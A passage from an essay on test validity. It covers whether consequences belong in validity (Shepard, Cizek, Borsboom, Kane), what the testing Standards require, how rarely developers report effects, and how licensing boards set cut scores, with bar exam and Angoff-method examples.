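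"Pass" and "fail" are themselves scores on a crude two-value scale, and readiness causes variation in them too. But this is equally true whether the passing line is at 610, 620 or nearly any other score that some candidates reach and others miss, so validity in this sense doesn't help in choosing the line.

The inference depends on what the attribute is like. If candidates were either ready or unready, with nobody in between, much as a person either carries a virus or does not, a passing score could be in the wrong place as a matter of fact, because it would fail ready candidates or pass unready ones. Borsboom criticises test theorists for dogmatically assuming that hidden attributes are always continuous, so he wouldn't rule this out in advance. For lawyers, though, Kane's view that competence comes in degrees seems much more plausible. A board that accepts both Kane's view and the causal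 definition will have to choose its passing score on grounds other than validity, and the definition doesn't prevent it from considering effects when it does so.

### Shepard's replies

Since the 1990s, Shepard has argued that use and consequences belong in validity. Newton and Shaw credit her 1997 contribution and Messick's work with showing that effects can be evidence about validity even on a narrow definition, as they were with Guion's golf balls. In her 2016 article, Shepard makes broader claims against both objections.

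Against Borsboom and colleagues, she argues that scores have several causes. An intelligence test might reflect both intelligence and opportunities to practise similar questions. Most people would dispute the validity of such a test, Shepard says, and the causal definition works only if the attribute accounts for all the variation in scores. This seems to misread the definition, which allows a valid test to be biased and imprecise and so must allow other causes. But a definition that allows so much has a problem of its own. In the model of the exam, let $a = 1$ and $b = 3$. Let readiness and typing speed be independent, each with a variance of 1, and let luck have a variance of 10. The share of the variation in scores that comes from readiness is then

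$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2 + 10} = \frac{1}{1 + 9 + 10} = 0.05.$$

Typing speed accounts for 45 per cent. The exam is valid on the causal definition, but no reasonable board would use it to license anyone. Borsboom and colleagues can reply that the board should reject it for bias and imprecision, which they treat as separate faults from invalidity. The reply is consistent, but it means that a board learns very little from hearing that an exam is valid.

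Shepard's second argument is that people who evaluate a finished test should consider its use, because its designers had to consider it from the beginning. A test for placing students in courses needs most of its precision near the cut score, while a test for comparing school systems has to be fair to each system's curriculum. A mathematics problem about the weight of snow on a roof may be excellent in a Colorado classroom but unfair in a test that compares Colorado with Florida.

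Shepard applies this argument to Cizek's own examples of evidence about meaning, such as a study that compares a test with a curriculum. When a state is replacing its curriculum, researchers can't begin such a study until they know what the test is for. A test of schools' progress towards the new curriculum should match that curriculum, but a test that decides diplomas should match the old one if that is what the pupils were taught. Cizek also describes college admission tests as measuring "preparation for success in college", and Shepard observes that this description already includes the intended use. If students with high scores still needed a remedial writing course, that would weaken both the interpretation and the use.

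This is a good argument that testers can't settle meaning before considering use, but it doesn't show that consequences belong to validity. To choose the right curriculum, researchers need to know that the test will decide diplomas, but not what becomes of pupils who leave school without one. Cizek could accept everything Shepard says about design and still keep his two questions.

An example she takes from Kane is harder for him to answer. A college uses an algebra test to send some students straight to calculus and others to a remedial course first. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the right algebra, that the remedial course teaches it, and that high scorers wouldn't benefit from the course too. Suppose, with invented marks, that low scorers who go straight to calculus average 50 and high scorers 70, and that the remedial course raises these averages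 to 60 and 80. The test has separated stronger students from weaker ones, but both groups gain 10 marks from the course, so these figures give no reason to send one group and not the other. If the course raised low scorers by 15 marks and did nothing for high scorers, the placement would make sense.

When the college says that the test puts students in the right course, part of what it claims is an effect. Shepard says the same about IQ tests and special education. In 1982, a National Research Council panel that Messick helped to lead examined why classes for children with intellectual disabilities contained so many boys and pupils from minorities. The panel concluded that an assessment was valid for placing children only if it led to teaching that helped them. It applied this to every kind of test, including reading tests, however well they measured. The panel objected that placement failed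 to deliver its intended benefit, a narrower complaint than that it did harm.

Shepard moves rather quickly from the claim that people should examine the benefits a testing programme promises to the claim that they must inevitably examine its side effects too. That is surely right as responsible policy, but a promised benefit is part of the claim under test in a way that an unforeseen side effect isn't. Shepard also leaves some things out of validity herself, such as the price of a test and whether a school district can afford the computers to run it. She does count a pupil's unfamiliarity with the computer, because it can obscure how well the pupil writes. The easy explanation is that unfamiliarity distorts the scores and price doesn't, but her opponents would explain it the same way. If side effects count for some other reason, it isn't obvious why costs don't.

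Her last argument concerns the public meaning of the word. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select employees for better jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that the tests were related to performance. The court said that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". A year later, in *Larry P. v. Riles*, a federal court in California stopped schools from using IQ tests to place Black children in separate classes for pupils with low scores. It accepted that wrong placements did lasting damage, because the classes taught social skills and grooming at the expense of academic work.

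According to Shepard, testers helped teach judges, officials and parents to take "valid" to mean "fit for its purpose". She says it would be a "bait-and-switch" to adopt a narrow technical meaning now and keep assuring the same people that tests are valid. She cites the number of people who look up test validity on Wikipedia, but that shows only how many people read the definition, not how they understand it. The court cases are better evidence. Borsboom, who read the handbook as an outsider, also found its ideas much easier to understand given their role in American courts. This role explains how the broad meaning took hold and gives testers a reason to be careful about what they tell a judge, but it doesn't oblige researchers to use that meaning among themselves.

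### How much of the dispute is about a word?

Newton and Shaw sort participants in the debate into four camps. Traditionalists count both measurement and prediction as validity. Liberals add the overall acceptability of a testing policy, including its social consequences. Conservatives such as Cizek restrict validity to the quality of measurement, and the "ultra-conservative" position is Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition. But Newton and Shaw find it hard to identify committed liberals, and think that Messick's early papers look liberal and his later ones much more traditional. Shepard, who took the liberal side in 2016, says in a note that her position is closer to moderate.

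Newton and Shaw think the camps mostly disagree about a label. Almost everyone agrees that people should evaluate both a test's technical quality and its social value. Logic can't determine which of these to call "validity", so each side argues from the likely effects of using the word its own way. Liberals fear that officials will treat good measurement as permission to use a test. Mehrens feared instead that people would reject an accurate interpretation because someone had based a bad decision on it. He also warned that "if validity is everything, then validity is nothing". Both fears are reasonable, and Newton and Shaw don't think either outweighs the other.

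Applying the definitions to the same cases is one way to test the diagnosis. The entries below are partly inferences, because only Shepard discusses special education and the price of a test at any length.

| Case | Shepard | Cizek | Borsboom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bar exam rewards fast typing as well as readiness | Less valid | Less valid | Valid but biased |
| An IQ test is accurate, but the special classes don't help | Invalid for placement | Valid scores, unjustified use | Valid, with placement a separate question |
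| An accurate bar exam leaves a county without lawyers | Probably a side effect to weigh in judging validity | A reason against the use | Outside validity |
| A good test costs too much | Outside validity | A reason against the use | Outside validity |

The facts are the same across each row, and the recommendations could be too. All of these writers could tell a school to stop placing children in classes that don't help, and a board to do something about the typing. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, holds that judging a use requires judging its consequences, and Cizek would agree as long as nobody called the result validity. Newton and Shaw even consider giving up the word "validity", and mention a 510-page language assessment textbook whose index has no entry for it.

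Some disagreements remain after the translation. Borsboom and colleagues' view requires attributes such as intelligence or readiness to exist and cause scores regardless of what anyone thinks about them. Shepard doubts that researchers can get at attributes independently of their own ways of knowing them. Ramminger and Jacobs, in *Primacy of theory?*, find some common ground on this point, because they read both the 2004 definition and the older theory of construct validity, on which Messick built, as treating validity as a criterion of successful measurement. Another disagreement is about how often effects expose a flaw in a test, and evidence could in principle resolve it.

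The last point concerns what people will do if the meaning of "validity" changes. Lee Cronbach, a psychologist who did much to develop the theory of validity, told his colleagues in 1988 that they could leave consequences out of the meaning of "validation" if they preferred, but could not deny the obligation to review them. Messick replied that this was too weak. He thought validity was the only genuine imperative in testing, so an obligation that didn't come from it would have no basis. That argument is doubtful, since people have plenty of reasons to avoid harming others that don't depend on test theory. But Messick may be right about how testing organisations will behave, because a duty outside the official definition of good work is easy to leave to someone else.

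## What do professional standards ask for, and what do test developers do?

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* officially defines good work for American testers. Three professional bodies, the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and NCME, have published it jointly since 1966. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues (2025), in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, say that court cases, policy documents and technical manuals often cite the book. The 2014 edition contains 240 numbered standards, and its first chapter provides the working definition of validity.

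That chapter, like its 1999 predecessor, treats validity as a single judgement that draws on five sources of evidence: the test's content, the thinking behind people's answers, how parts of the test relate to one another, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of testing. The wording suggests some unease about the last of these. The titles of the other four sections begin "Evidence Based on", but the fifth is "Evidence for Validity and Consequences of Testing", which could mean that consequences are a separate subject. A later heading in the same chapter does call them evidence.

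### Promised benefits

If a developer promises that using the scores will bring some benefit, the 2014 *Standards* make evidence of that benefit part of validation. The book's examples include lower training costs for an employer who hires by test score and keeping unqualified people out of a profession. So anyone who says a bar exam protects clients should have some evidence that it does.

The evidence needed therefore depends on the claim. In the chapter's main illustration, a school district tests young children and keeps those with low scores out of kindergarten. A study showing that high scorers do better at kindergarten tasks is enough if the district claims only that. It is not enough to support a claim that screening does children the most good, because the low scorers might gain the most from kindergarten. Shepard's algebra example works the same way.

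A developer could take advantage of this by promising only to predict kindergarten performance. It would then not have to prove anything about children's welfare, even if it knew that its customers would use the scores to turn children away. The *Standards* partly address this problem by requiring developers to caution users about likely interpretations that nobody has evaluated, and by requiring the district to evaluate its own admissions policy. But this leaves the harder study to the district, which probably has less money and expertise for research than the company.

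Officials may claim benefits for testing that have little to do with what the scores mean, such as motivating pupils or pushing teachers to improve their lessons. Under the *Standards*, anyone who makes such a claim must supply evidence for it, which counts alongside the validity evidence in the overall decision about whether to test.

### Side effects

The 2014 edition adopts Messick's condition for unintended effects almost unchanged, as the 1999 edition did. One of its examples is a hiring test that requires sophisticated reading for a job that needs very little. The scores don't predict performance comparably for every group, even if they correlate with performance overall.

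The treatment of omissions is more surprising. A test that leaves out some relevant skills may still be adequate for some purposes. But if testers could easily have assessed those skills, and leaving them out noticeably changes the selection rates of particular groups, the claim of comparable prediction fails. Suppose that one group of law graduates outscores another by 10 points on a bar exam's written tasks, but would outscore it by only 1 point on interviewing clients, which the exam omits. If interviewing made up a third of the exam, the gap would be

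$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = 7 \text{ points.}$$

The omission adds 3 points to the gap, which can decide the result for many people near a passing score. If the two groups had differed equally on both skills, the same omission might have been tolerable. So the size of an effect is more than a clue to a flaw, because it helps determine whether an omission is serious enough to count as one.

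Side effects that nobody can trace to a flaw fall outside validity. The chapter describes a personality test that predicts job performance but that some applicants see as an invasion of privacy, which makes them think worse of the employer. Two employers could agree completely about the test's validity, yet one might keep it and the other drop it. Deciding whether to use a test requires validity evidence, but it also involves weighing benefits against drawbacks. Cizek likewise puts the question of what scores mean before the question of whether to use them, but he would also exclude promised benefits from validation.

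The standard on unintended consequences applies only after somebody has noticed one. Someone should then try to find out whether it comes from a flaw in the test, and the people who decided to use the test are responsible for making sure this happens. Elsewhere the chapter encourages testers to anticipate side effects from experience in other settings, but it doesn't require a general search for them.

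### A revision and a new handbook

The three organisations appointed a committee of sixteen in June 2024 to revise the *Standards* (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). Committee members described their progress and asked for reactions in three joint sessions at AERA's annual meeting, held April 8–12, 2026 (UNC School of Education, 2026). The second and third sessions dealt with major changes to the chapters on running tests and on particular uses, such as hiring and school accountability. The 1999 edition went through three rounds of public comment before approval, and the 2014 edition followed much the same process. If this committee does the same, the 2014 wording on consequences may remain official for some time.

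NCME had asked its members in early 2023 what they wanted from a new edition. It invited about 1,700 people and received 69 usable responses (4 per cent). Zahner and colleagues counted 51 comments on diversity, equity and inclusion, and 24 on artificial intelligence and automation. Only 14 comments proposed validity as a major new topic, and several of those were requests for practical help, such as guidance on how much validation is sufficient. More emphasis on consequential evidence appears among the miscellaneous suggestions. So few people replied that the survey is a poor guide to members' opinions. Some respondents may also have expressed an interest in effects through their comments on equity. One wanted the *Standards* to say what testers should do about the "disparate impacts of testing".

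Suzanne Lane and Scott Marion wrote the validity chapter in the fifth edition of *Educational Measurement*, the successor to the edition that Borsboom reviewed. Marion previewed the chapter's position in the Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022), based on his remarks on a conference panel with Lane and Cizek. He and Lane thought it was "time to put this debate about consequences to bed" and accept that consequences are central to evaluating validity. Marion reasons that people design nearly all tests to support some action, and actions have consequences.

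His main example is the through-year test, which pupils take in several parts during the school year instead of all at once at the end. States need it to produce a defensible annual result, and its supporters say teachers can also use the earlier results to improve their lessons. Marion had not yet seen the evidence or arguments needed to support many of these claims. He also worried that using one system both to guide teaching and to hold schools accountable could cause harm.

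The example supports a narrower conclusion than his. Better lessons are a promised benefit, and the 2014 *Standards* already require evidence for promised benefits. Cizek would require it too, as part of what he calls justification. The worry about accountability is closer to what is in dispute. If teachers drilled pupils for the autumn test because it counted towards the school's rating, the scores could become misleading, as in Hubley and Zumbo's numeracy example, and Messick's condition would cover that. But if the extra testing only made pupils miserable, the fact that actions have consequences wouldn't explain why their misery is a question of validity rather than part of the decision about using the test.

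### How often does anyone report effects?

Published evidence about consequences is scarce, whatever the official texts require. Cizek, Rosenberg and Koons (2008) recorded which kinds of validity evidence appeared in reviews of 283 tests in the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, a reference work in which independent experts evaluate published tests. They found almost nothing on consequences. Because reviewers can overlook evidence and researchers may publish it elsewhere, Cizek, Bowen and Church (2010) searched measurement journals and conference presentations, and again found almost nothing.

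Medical education has done a little better. Cook and Lineberry (2016) drew together three systematic reviews of how researchers validate assessments of doctors, students and their teachers.

| Subject of the review | Reported evidence about consequences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of clinical teaching | 2 of 22 | 9% |
| Assessments that use simulation | 20 of 417 | 5% |
| Direct observation of trainees' clinical skills | 11 of 55 | 20% |

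Even these figures overstate how often studies looked for effects. Of the 20 simulation studies, 14 only set a passing score. Three compared the number of people who passed with the number the researchers had expected, and one considered whether part of the assessment worked differently for different groups. That leaves 2 of 417 studies, or about 0.5 per cent, that looked for an effect on students or patients. None reported an effect that the researchers hadn't anticipated. Cook and Lineberry suggest that setting a passing score might be better called "preconsequences" evidence, since it comes before any effects.

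In one of the two remaining studies, trainees had to practise keyhole surgery on a simulator until they matched experts in the smoothness of their movements as well as in speed. Four of them needed extra practice to meet the smoothness requirement, an average of 25 more repetitions. In a study from the direct-observation review, senior doctors watched interns examine patients and gave them feedback, but the interns recalled only 46 per cent of the points the doctors had recorded.

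Both results are about whether an assessment works as teaching, and under the *Standards* they would be validity evidence only if someone had promised that the assessment would teach. Cook and Lineberry use a much broader definition. They compare an assessment to a mammogram, which is worth having only if the women who have it fare better as a result, and they consider consequences the most important source of validity evidence. Their range of 5 to 20 per cent therefore includes effects that are unrelated to any flaw in measurement. A count restricted to Messick's condition would presumably be lower.

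### Why is there so little?

Cizek's explanation is that test developers reject the idea that consequences are evidence of validity. Hubley and Zumbo think developers don't understand it. We can't tell which explanation is right from the two surveys by Cizek and his co-authors, because they recorded what was missing but not why. Cook and Lineberry say the cause is not fully known, but lean towards misunderstanding. Educators who learned the older categories of validity can match most of the five sources to something familiar, but not consequences or evidence about how people arrive at their answers.

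The second unfamiliar category, evidence of how candidates think, can help compare the explanations because hardly anyone objects on principle to studying it. If developers neglect this evidence about as much as they neglect consequences, objections on principle can't be the main reason they neglect consequences. Asking developers directly would be a better test.

There may also be a practical explanation, whatever developers believe. A company can check a test's content and the consistency of its scores before selling it, but most effects appear only after people have used the test for a while. Cook and Lineberry therefore recommend starting with the cheaper kinds of evidence and moving on to consequences if the results are good. A project that runs out of money will tend to stop before it studies consequences.

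Tracing the effects is expensive too. Cook and Lineberry's most straightforward design assigns people at random to take a test or not. A medical school could do this with a practice exam, but a licensing board could hardly let a random half of law graduates practise without passing anything. It would have to compare groups that already exist, and serious failures are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of lawyers who passed comfortably later face a serious complaint, against 1.5 per cent of those who barely passed. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs roughly

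$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.015 \times 0.985)}{(0.015 - 0.01)^2} \approx 7{,}700$$

lawyers in each group. Even then the cause would be uncertain, because those who barely passed may have found jobs with less supervision.

It is also unclear who should pay for studying a test's effects. Marion lists among the obstacles to validation that developers and users each hold the other responsible. The *Standards* make users responsible for following up unintended effects, but a school district or an employer has little reason to publish what it finds, and sometimes a legal reason not to. Some evidence may therefore exist that neither of Cizek's surveys could have found. Marion adds that evaluators can rarely tell a state to abandon a test already in use, so officials mostly want to know how to repair it.

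If cost and delay are the main obstacles, evidence about consequences should be more common where effects are quick and cheap to observe. The figures from medical education fit this to some extent. The highest share, 20 per cent, is for direct observation, where a researcher can find out at the end of the same session what an intern remembers. But direct observation is also a common way to teach, so researchers who study it may be more interested in whether trainees improve.

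## Is a cut score different from a test in this respect?

When a board moves a passing score, it changes what happens to people without changing what any score means. Effects that are not evidence of what a score means might therefore still be evidence of where the passing score should be set. Michael Kane has made the fullest case for this, partly in answer to a critic who thought that passing scores had no proper basis.

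### Glass's complaint

The critic was Gene Glass, an education researcher at the University of Colorado. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, reviewed six ways of setting a cut score and concluded that each was either openly arbitrary or built on arbitrary premises. The argument became widely known when a journal published it in 1978. Glass had asked specialists how they chose their own cut scores. One always required two-thirds of the questions because he was a "liberal guy", while others required 70 or 90 per cent. None of them considered how hard the questions would be. On a reading test for second-graders, 56 per cent of pupils picked out the word "firm" and 88 per cent picked out "girl", although both questions were written for the same narrow objective. A rule such as "8 out of 10 correct" would be much harder to meet with questions like the first than with questions like the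 second.

More careful methods did not reassure Glass. In a study by Andrews and Hecht, eight judges used two established methods to set a standard for the same 180-question certification exam. By one method, a minimally competent candidate should answer 69 per cent of the questions correctly, and by the other only 46 per cent. Glass estimated that 7 per cent of candidates would pass at the higher standard and 63 per cent at the lower. His estimate assumes that the average candidate gets half the questions right, which seems low for a professional exam. If the average were 70 per cent, with the same spread of scores, about 53 per cent would pass at the higher standard and 97 per cent at the lower, so the choice of method would still make a very large difference.

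Glass also doubted that "minimal competence" refers to anything. Toxicologists once spoke of a minimal lethal dose, but one argued in 1927 that no dose kills every animal of a species while a slightly smaller dose kills none. Similarly, for any typing speed proposed as the minimum for a secretary, some working secretaries will type more slowly. Glass claimed, without giving figures, that passing scores for barbers, dentists and physicians depend almost entirely on supply and demand for their labour. He meant this as a criticism of how the scores were set, whereas Kane later treated the supply of practitioners as something a board should consider.

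### From judgement to purpose

Popham and several others replied that standards rest on judgement but need not be capricious. Kane adds in The Bar Examiner that courts use "arbitrary" for unreasonable decisions, not for every choice among legitimate options. Kane and Kane cite an American food assistance programme with a monthly income limit of $1,307. Someone who earns a dollar more is just as short of food, but a programme that serves millions needs a limit somewhere.

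This is a good defence of having a line, but it doesn't justify putting it in any particular place. Andrews and Hecht's judges weren't capricious either. They had written questions for the exam and worked through it methodically, but where the line fell still depended on which method they used. Anyone who wants to defend 69 per cent against 46 needs something besides the judges' opinions to check it against.

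If there were a true cut score to estimate, it would provide such a check. The teaching module *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) reports that specialists increasingly gave up this idea after the debate. It quotes Shepard's 1984 remark that the standard is "a psychological construct in the judges' minds". Kane and Kane conclude that people set passing scores rather than find them. They think it makes little sense to ask whether a passing score is accurate, and that the right question is whether it achieves its purpose at an acceptable cost.

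A similar idea was already around in 1978. In the blog post *Cut scores and democracy*, Dorn reads Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven as justifying arbitrary cut scores by their use in improving education, though he isn't sure this is quite fair to them. If it is, Popham was defending cut scores by their effects two decades before he argued for keeping effects out of validity. The two positions are consistent, since a cut score can be worth having for reasons unrelated to validity.

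Glass relied on effects too. In 1975 a Florida school district replaced its old definition of mental retardation, an IQ below 75, with one that combined several cut-offs. So few pupils met the new definition that ordinary classes filled up with children whom the teachers had no training or materials to teach. After a chaotic month the district went back to the old rule. Glass thought it should have lowered the IQ line slightly, so that special classes held 7 or 8 per cent of pupils instead of 10, and then watched how the schools coped before going further. He treated the effects of moving a line as the best available evidence about whether to move it again. He admitted that this only postpones the problem, because somebody still has to decide how much change is enough.

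### Two assumptions and a bar exam

Kane (1994), in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores*, holds that the interpretation of a passing score depends on two assumptions. The *descriptive assumption* is that the score matches the performance standard, so that people who pass generally meet the standard and people who fail generally don't. The *policy assumption* is that the standard is reasonable, given the purpose of the decision.

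For the new bar exam, the descriptive assumption is that candidates at or above the cut score resemble the panel's minimally qualified candidate. A board could test this by asking supervisors whether lawyers who barely passed can handle routine matters with little help. The policy assumption is that such a lawyer is good enough to license, and that requiring more would do more harm than good. Information about who fits the description could not establish the policy assumption.

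Client complaints might bear on either assumption. Suppose complaints about first-year lawyers rise from 100 to 160 a year, although the number of new lawyers stays the same. If most of the extra complaints concern routine matters, the exam is probably passing people who don't meet the standard, which counts against the descriptive assumption. If most concern court filings, where the panel expected new lawyers to need help, the lawyers may be exactly as the panel described them, and clients may need more than the panel asked for. The complaints would then cast doubt on the policy assumption rather than the descriptive one, unless the real fault lies with firms that don't supervise their new lawyers.

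A shortage of lawyers usually bears on the policy assumption. If everyone who failed the exam did fall short of the description, a county without lawyers is not evidence that the exam misclassified them, but it may be evidence that the description is too demanding.

Under Messick's condition, this county's lack of lawyers would have no bearing on validity, because no flaw in the measurement caused it. The lack is harder to dismiss when the question is whether a passing score is valid. Somebody has to defend the policy assumption, and the standard's effects on the public are obvious evidence to consider. So a cut score seems open to a kind of evidence that an interpretation of scores is not.

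An effect is evidence about where a cut score should be set only if moving the cut score would change the effect. If lowering the passing score from 620 to 610 gave a state 100 more lawyers a year, but only two of them settled in counties that had none, the shortage in those counties would be a weak argument against 620, and paying lawyers to move there would probably work better.

The policy assumption is about the performance standard, not the passing score. If a board lowers the passing score to relieve a shortage but leaves the description of the standard unchanged, it will start to license people who don't fit that description. To keep both assumptions true, the board also has to rewrite the description and say openly that it now accepts a lower standard.

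### How far effects can narrow the choice

Kane develops the method in a chapter of Blömeke and Gustafsson's *Standard Setting in Education* (2017). The goal of a standard suggests a lower bound for the cut score and its side effects suggest an upper bound, but this reasoning doesn't yield an exact number. For example, a ferry needs at least one life jacket for each person on board and should have some spares, but not so many that they get in the crew's way or make the service too expensive.

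How close together the bounds lie depends on how sharply the benefit rises. Kane borrows a curve from medicine that relates the dose of a drug, $x$, to the response, $R$:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(x - 30)}}.$$

The response rises from 10 to 90 per cent of its maximum over a range of about $4.4/a$ units. Kane draws the curve for three values of $a$. When $a = 2$, the range is about 2 units, and almost anyone would choose a dose just above 30. When $a = 0.2$, it is 22 units. When $a = 0.05$, it is 88 units, wider than his graph's whole dose scale, and no dose stands out. Kane and Kane say that high-stakes exams usually resemble the last case. For a bar exam, then, we can probably use effects to rule out absurd passing scores, but seldom to choose between 610 and 620.

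The same evidence can also support a lower bound for one cut score and an upper bound for another. Kane discusses a study of American students who avoided remedial courses and averaged B− or better at four-year colleges. Their average score on a national test in the last year of high school was just below the level the test's governing board calls proficient. Kane suggests that this result could serve as a fairly high lower bound for a cut score meant to identify students who are fully prepared for demanding college work. It could serve as an upper bound for a cut score that decides who gets a high school diploma, since many people who deserve a diploma never go to a four-year college.

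The effects of a standard can also conflict. Glass describes an experiment by James Block, who had groups of eighth-graders study matrix algebra until they could answer 65, 75, 85 or 95 per cent of the questions on a test. Block found that the 95 per cent standard was best for learning and the 85 per cent standard best for pupils' attitudes. Glass doubted the second finding but pointed out that even if it were right, a school would still have to decide how much learning to give up for a better attitude. This is the problem of the weight $w$ in the bar exam example, and more data on effects would not solve it.

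Kane's chapter mentions several other effects that could help set an upper bound. Besides making services scarcer and more expensive, a higher standard for a licence can produce adverse impact, a much lower pass rate for one group than for another. In schools, higher cut scores may encourage cheating, a narrower curriculum and teaching to the test. Kane treats these as side effects to weigh against the goal, which is a matter of policy, but teaching to the test can also make the descriptive assumption fail. As with Hubley and Zumbo's numeracy test, drilling can make a passing score mean less than it did.

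Kane concludes that a cut score is valid if decisions based on it are reasonable, broadly acceptable and consistent, and have mostly good consequences. Broad acceptance seems the weakest of these requirements. Licensed lawyers gain from having fewer competitors, so they may find a high passing score acceptable.

### Would Popham accept this?

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane argues that bad consequences can make a use of scores unacceptable without necessarily invalidating the interpretation behind it. Nor is validating the interpretation enough to validate the use. A state could therefore abandon a passing score of 620 because it harmed rural counties, and still believe that candidates at 620 are more ready to practise than candidates at 610.

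This gives Popham most of what he wanted, because an inference can be accurate even when the use isn't worthwhile, and vice versa. Shepard thinks Kane's approach also answers the complaint that a wider concept of validity is too complicated, because researchers who follow it start with the claims that matter most. For a passing score, that leaves two assumptions to check.

Popham could still say that the policy assumption has nothing to do with validity. Kane's argument doesn't require him to use the word, and a board could investigate shortages just as thoroughly as a matter of policy. *A System of Performance Standards*, a conference paper, proposes something close to this. It warns that laws are stretching the meaning of cut scores, for example by judging teachers with cut scores that describe what pupils know. It recommends that officials consider consequences when they set standards,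 through policy reviews that its subtitle calls "an additional layer of validity". Popham could accept these reviews without counting them as part of validity.

It is harder to stop treating effects as part of validity for a cut score than for a test. Without effects, there is still plenty to validate in an exam, but a passing score has only the descriptive assumption left, and a ridiculous standard could satisfy it. For example, a board might define a competent lawyer as one who has memorised the whole tax code, and then find the score that picks out exactly those people. The practical solution is probably to say which assumption has failed. "The passing score is invalid" could mean that incompetent people are practising law or that competent ones are too scarce, and the public should respond differently to each.

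### When the standard is vague

Kane's solution works less well when the performance standard is vague. In The Bar Examiner he distinguishes uncertainty about the standard from uncertainty about the score that represents it, and considers the first more serious. People may disagree about how far a lifeguard should have to swim before towing someone back, but the purpose of the job limits that disagreement. There is no similar limit on how much mathematics a high school diploma should require, because future engineers need a great deal and many other people get by with arithmetic, so there is no clear basis for setting even a rough requirement.

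Kane describes the standard and the passing score as two sides of a coin, with the passing score as the standard's working version. That creates a further problem if the standard's written description is vague. Suppose a state's description says only that a lawyer must be "ready to practise", and the board raises the passing score from 610 to 620. A critic points to lawyers who scored 615 under the old rule and have done good work since. The board can reply that it now expects more of a lawyer who is ready. The description hasn't changed, but the standard has moved with the passing score, so no evidence could show a mismatch between them.

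The descriptive assumption is then true by definition, so only the policy assumption remains in question. Effects can still show whether the state is better off with a cut score of 620. But nobody can tell whether a client's complaint reveals a badly placed cut score or a low standard without a description of what a licensed lawyer is able to do.

The new bar exam's description of a minimally qualified candidate is better than this, because it describes a new lawyer who will need help when writing to a court. If a state raised its passing score until only people who could write to a court unaided passed, anyone could see that the description no longer fitted. A ten-point change is harder to judge. The panel wrote a single description for the exam, but Washington chose a passing score of 610 and Ohio chose 620. Either the description is loose enough to cover both scores or at least one state's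 score is wrong, and we can't tell which from the wording alone. A board could make small changes easier to detect by publishing work from candidates just above the old passing score and just above the new one, so that readers could judge whether the state still required the same level of competence.

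## How do effects enter when a cut score is set?

Kane's policy assumption gives a licensing board a reason to consider the effects of a cut score, but not a method for doing so. In practice there are three main methods. The board can show pass rates to the judges who recommend the cut score. It can ask them in advance which pass rates they would accept, and use a formula to reach a compromise. Or it can estimate how much harm each kind of wrong decision does and choose the cut score that does the least harm.

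None of these changes what a score of 615 means, but they can change the meaning of "pass".

### Rounds of judgement

Boards setting a cut score for a professional exam usually start with a method that the American testing specialist William Angoff described in 1971. Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues (2018) explain how boards now use it in *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs*. A panel of practitioners first agrees on what a minimally qualified candidate can do. After practising on a few questions, each judge works through the exam alone and estimates what percentage of these candidates would answer each question correctly. The average over all judges and questions is the recommended cut score.

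Judges then usually get feedback and a chance to change their estimates. Cizek, in *Setting Passing Scores*, gives an example with 13 judges and 10 questions. Between the first and second rounds, the range of the judges' personal averages narrowed from 57–82 per cent to 63–79 per cent, while the panel's average rose only from 72.6 to 73.8. Since a candidate can't answer a fraction of a question, both panel averages mean 8 correct answers out of 10, so the second round didn't change who would pass. Cizek warns that closer agreement isn't always an improvement, because one dominant member can produce it.

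*Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) mentions feedback on how much the judges' ratings vary, how a judge compares with the rest of the panel, and the likely impact on candidates. *Impact data* are figures on how many people would pass at each possible cut score. Many panels also see data on individual questions, such as the percentage of past candidates who answered each one correctly. Judges can use a question's difficulty to correct their estimates for that question, but a pass rate shows the effect on candidates without showing which estimates, if any, are wrong.

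Judges who see pass rates before they rate anything can work backwards from the rate they want. In a version of the method by Richard Jaeger, an American measurement researcher, judges see anticipated pass and failure rates only after their first judgements, so the board has a record of what the panel thought before it knew the effects. Fabrey and colleagues describe a sequence in which judges rate a question, discuss it, see its difficulty and rate it again before they go on to the next one. This saves a meeting, but by the twentieth question a judge has seen nineteen difficulty figures, so even the judge's first rating of that question is not independent of the data.

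A board can also withhold the pass rates from the panel and consider them itself when it receives the recommendation. The panel is then clearly responsible for judging competence, and the board for the effects. But if the panel has misjudged how hard the exam is, its members never find out and can't correct the mistake.

The 1999 edition of the *Standards* appears to forbid some uses of pass rates in setting a cut score. Cizek and colleagues report that it said the passing level on a credentialing exam should depend on the knowledge and skills the occupation needs, and that nobody should adjust it "to regulate the number or proportion of persons passing". A panel can use pass rates to check its estimates without breaking this rule, but it can't use them to reach a target. Outsiders can't easily tell which a panel has done, because in both cases the judges see the pass rates and then change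 the cut score. Asking judges to write down why they changed an estimate would help.

### How far do judges move?

Judges seem to be poor at estimating how hard questions are without performance data. Clauser, Swanson and Harik (2002) compared the initial and final ratings of three groups of judges. Discussion brought the ratings within each group closer together, but they matched the actual difficulty of the questions better only after the judges saw how candidates had performed.

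Seeing examinee performance data clearly changes judges' ratings, but the judges might be correcting mistakes or merely copying the data. Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009) investigated this in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* by giving some false data to judges for a medical licensing exam. In the first study, they randomly raised or lowered the difficulty figures for about half of the questions by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 standard deviations, which mostly changed the figures only slightly. In the second, they gave half of the questions the performance figures of a different question. In both studies, the judges changed their ratings substantially whether or not the data were accurate.

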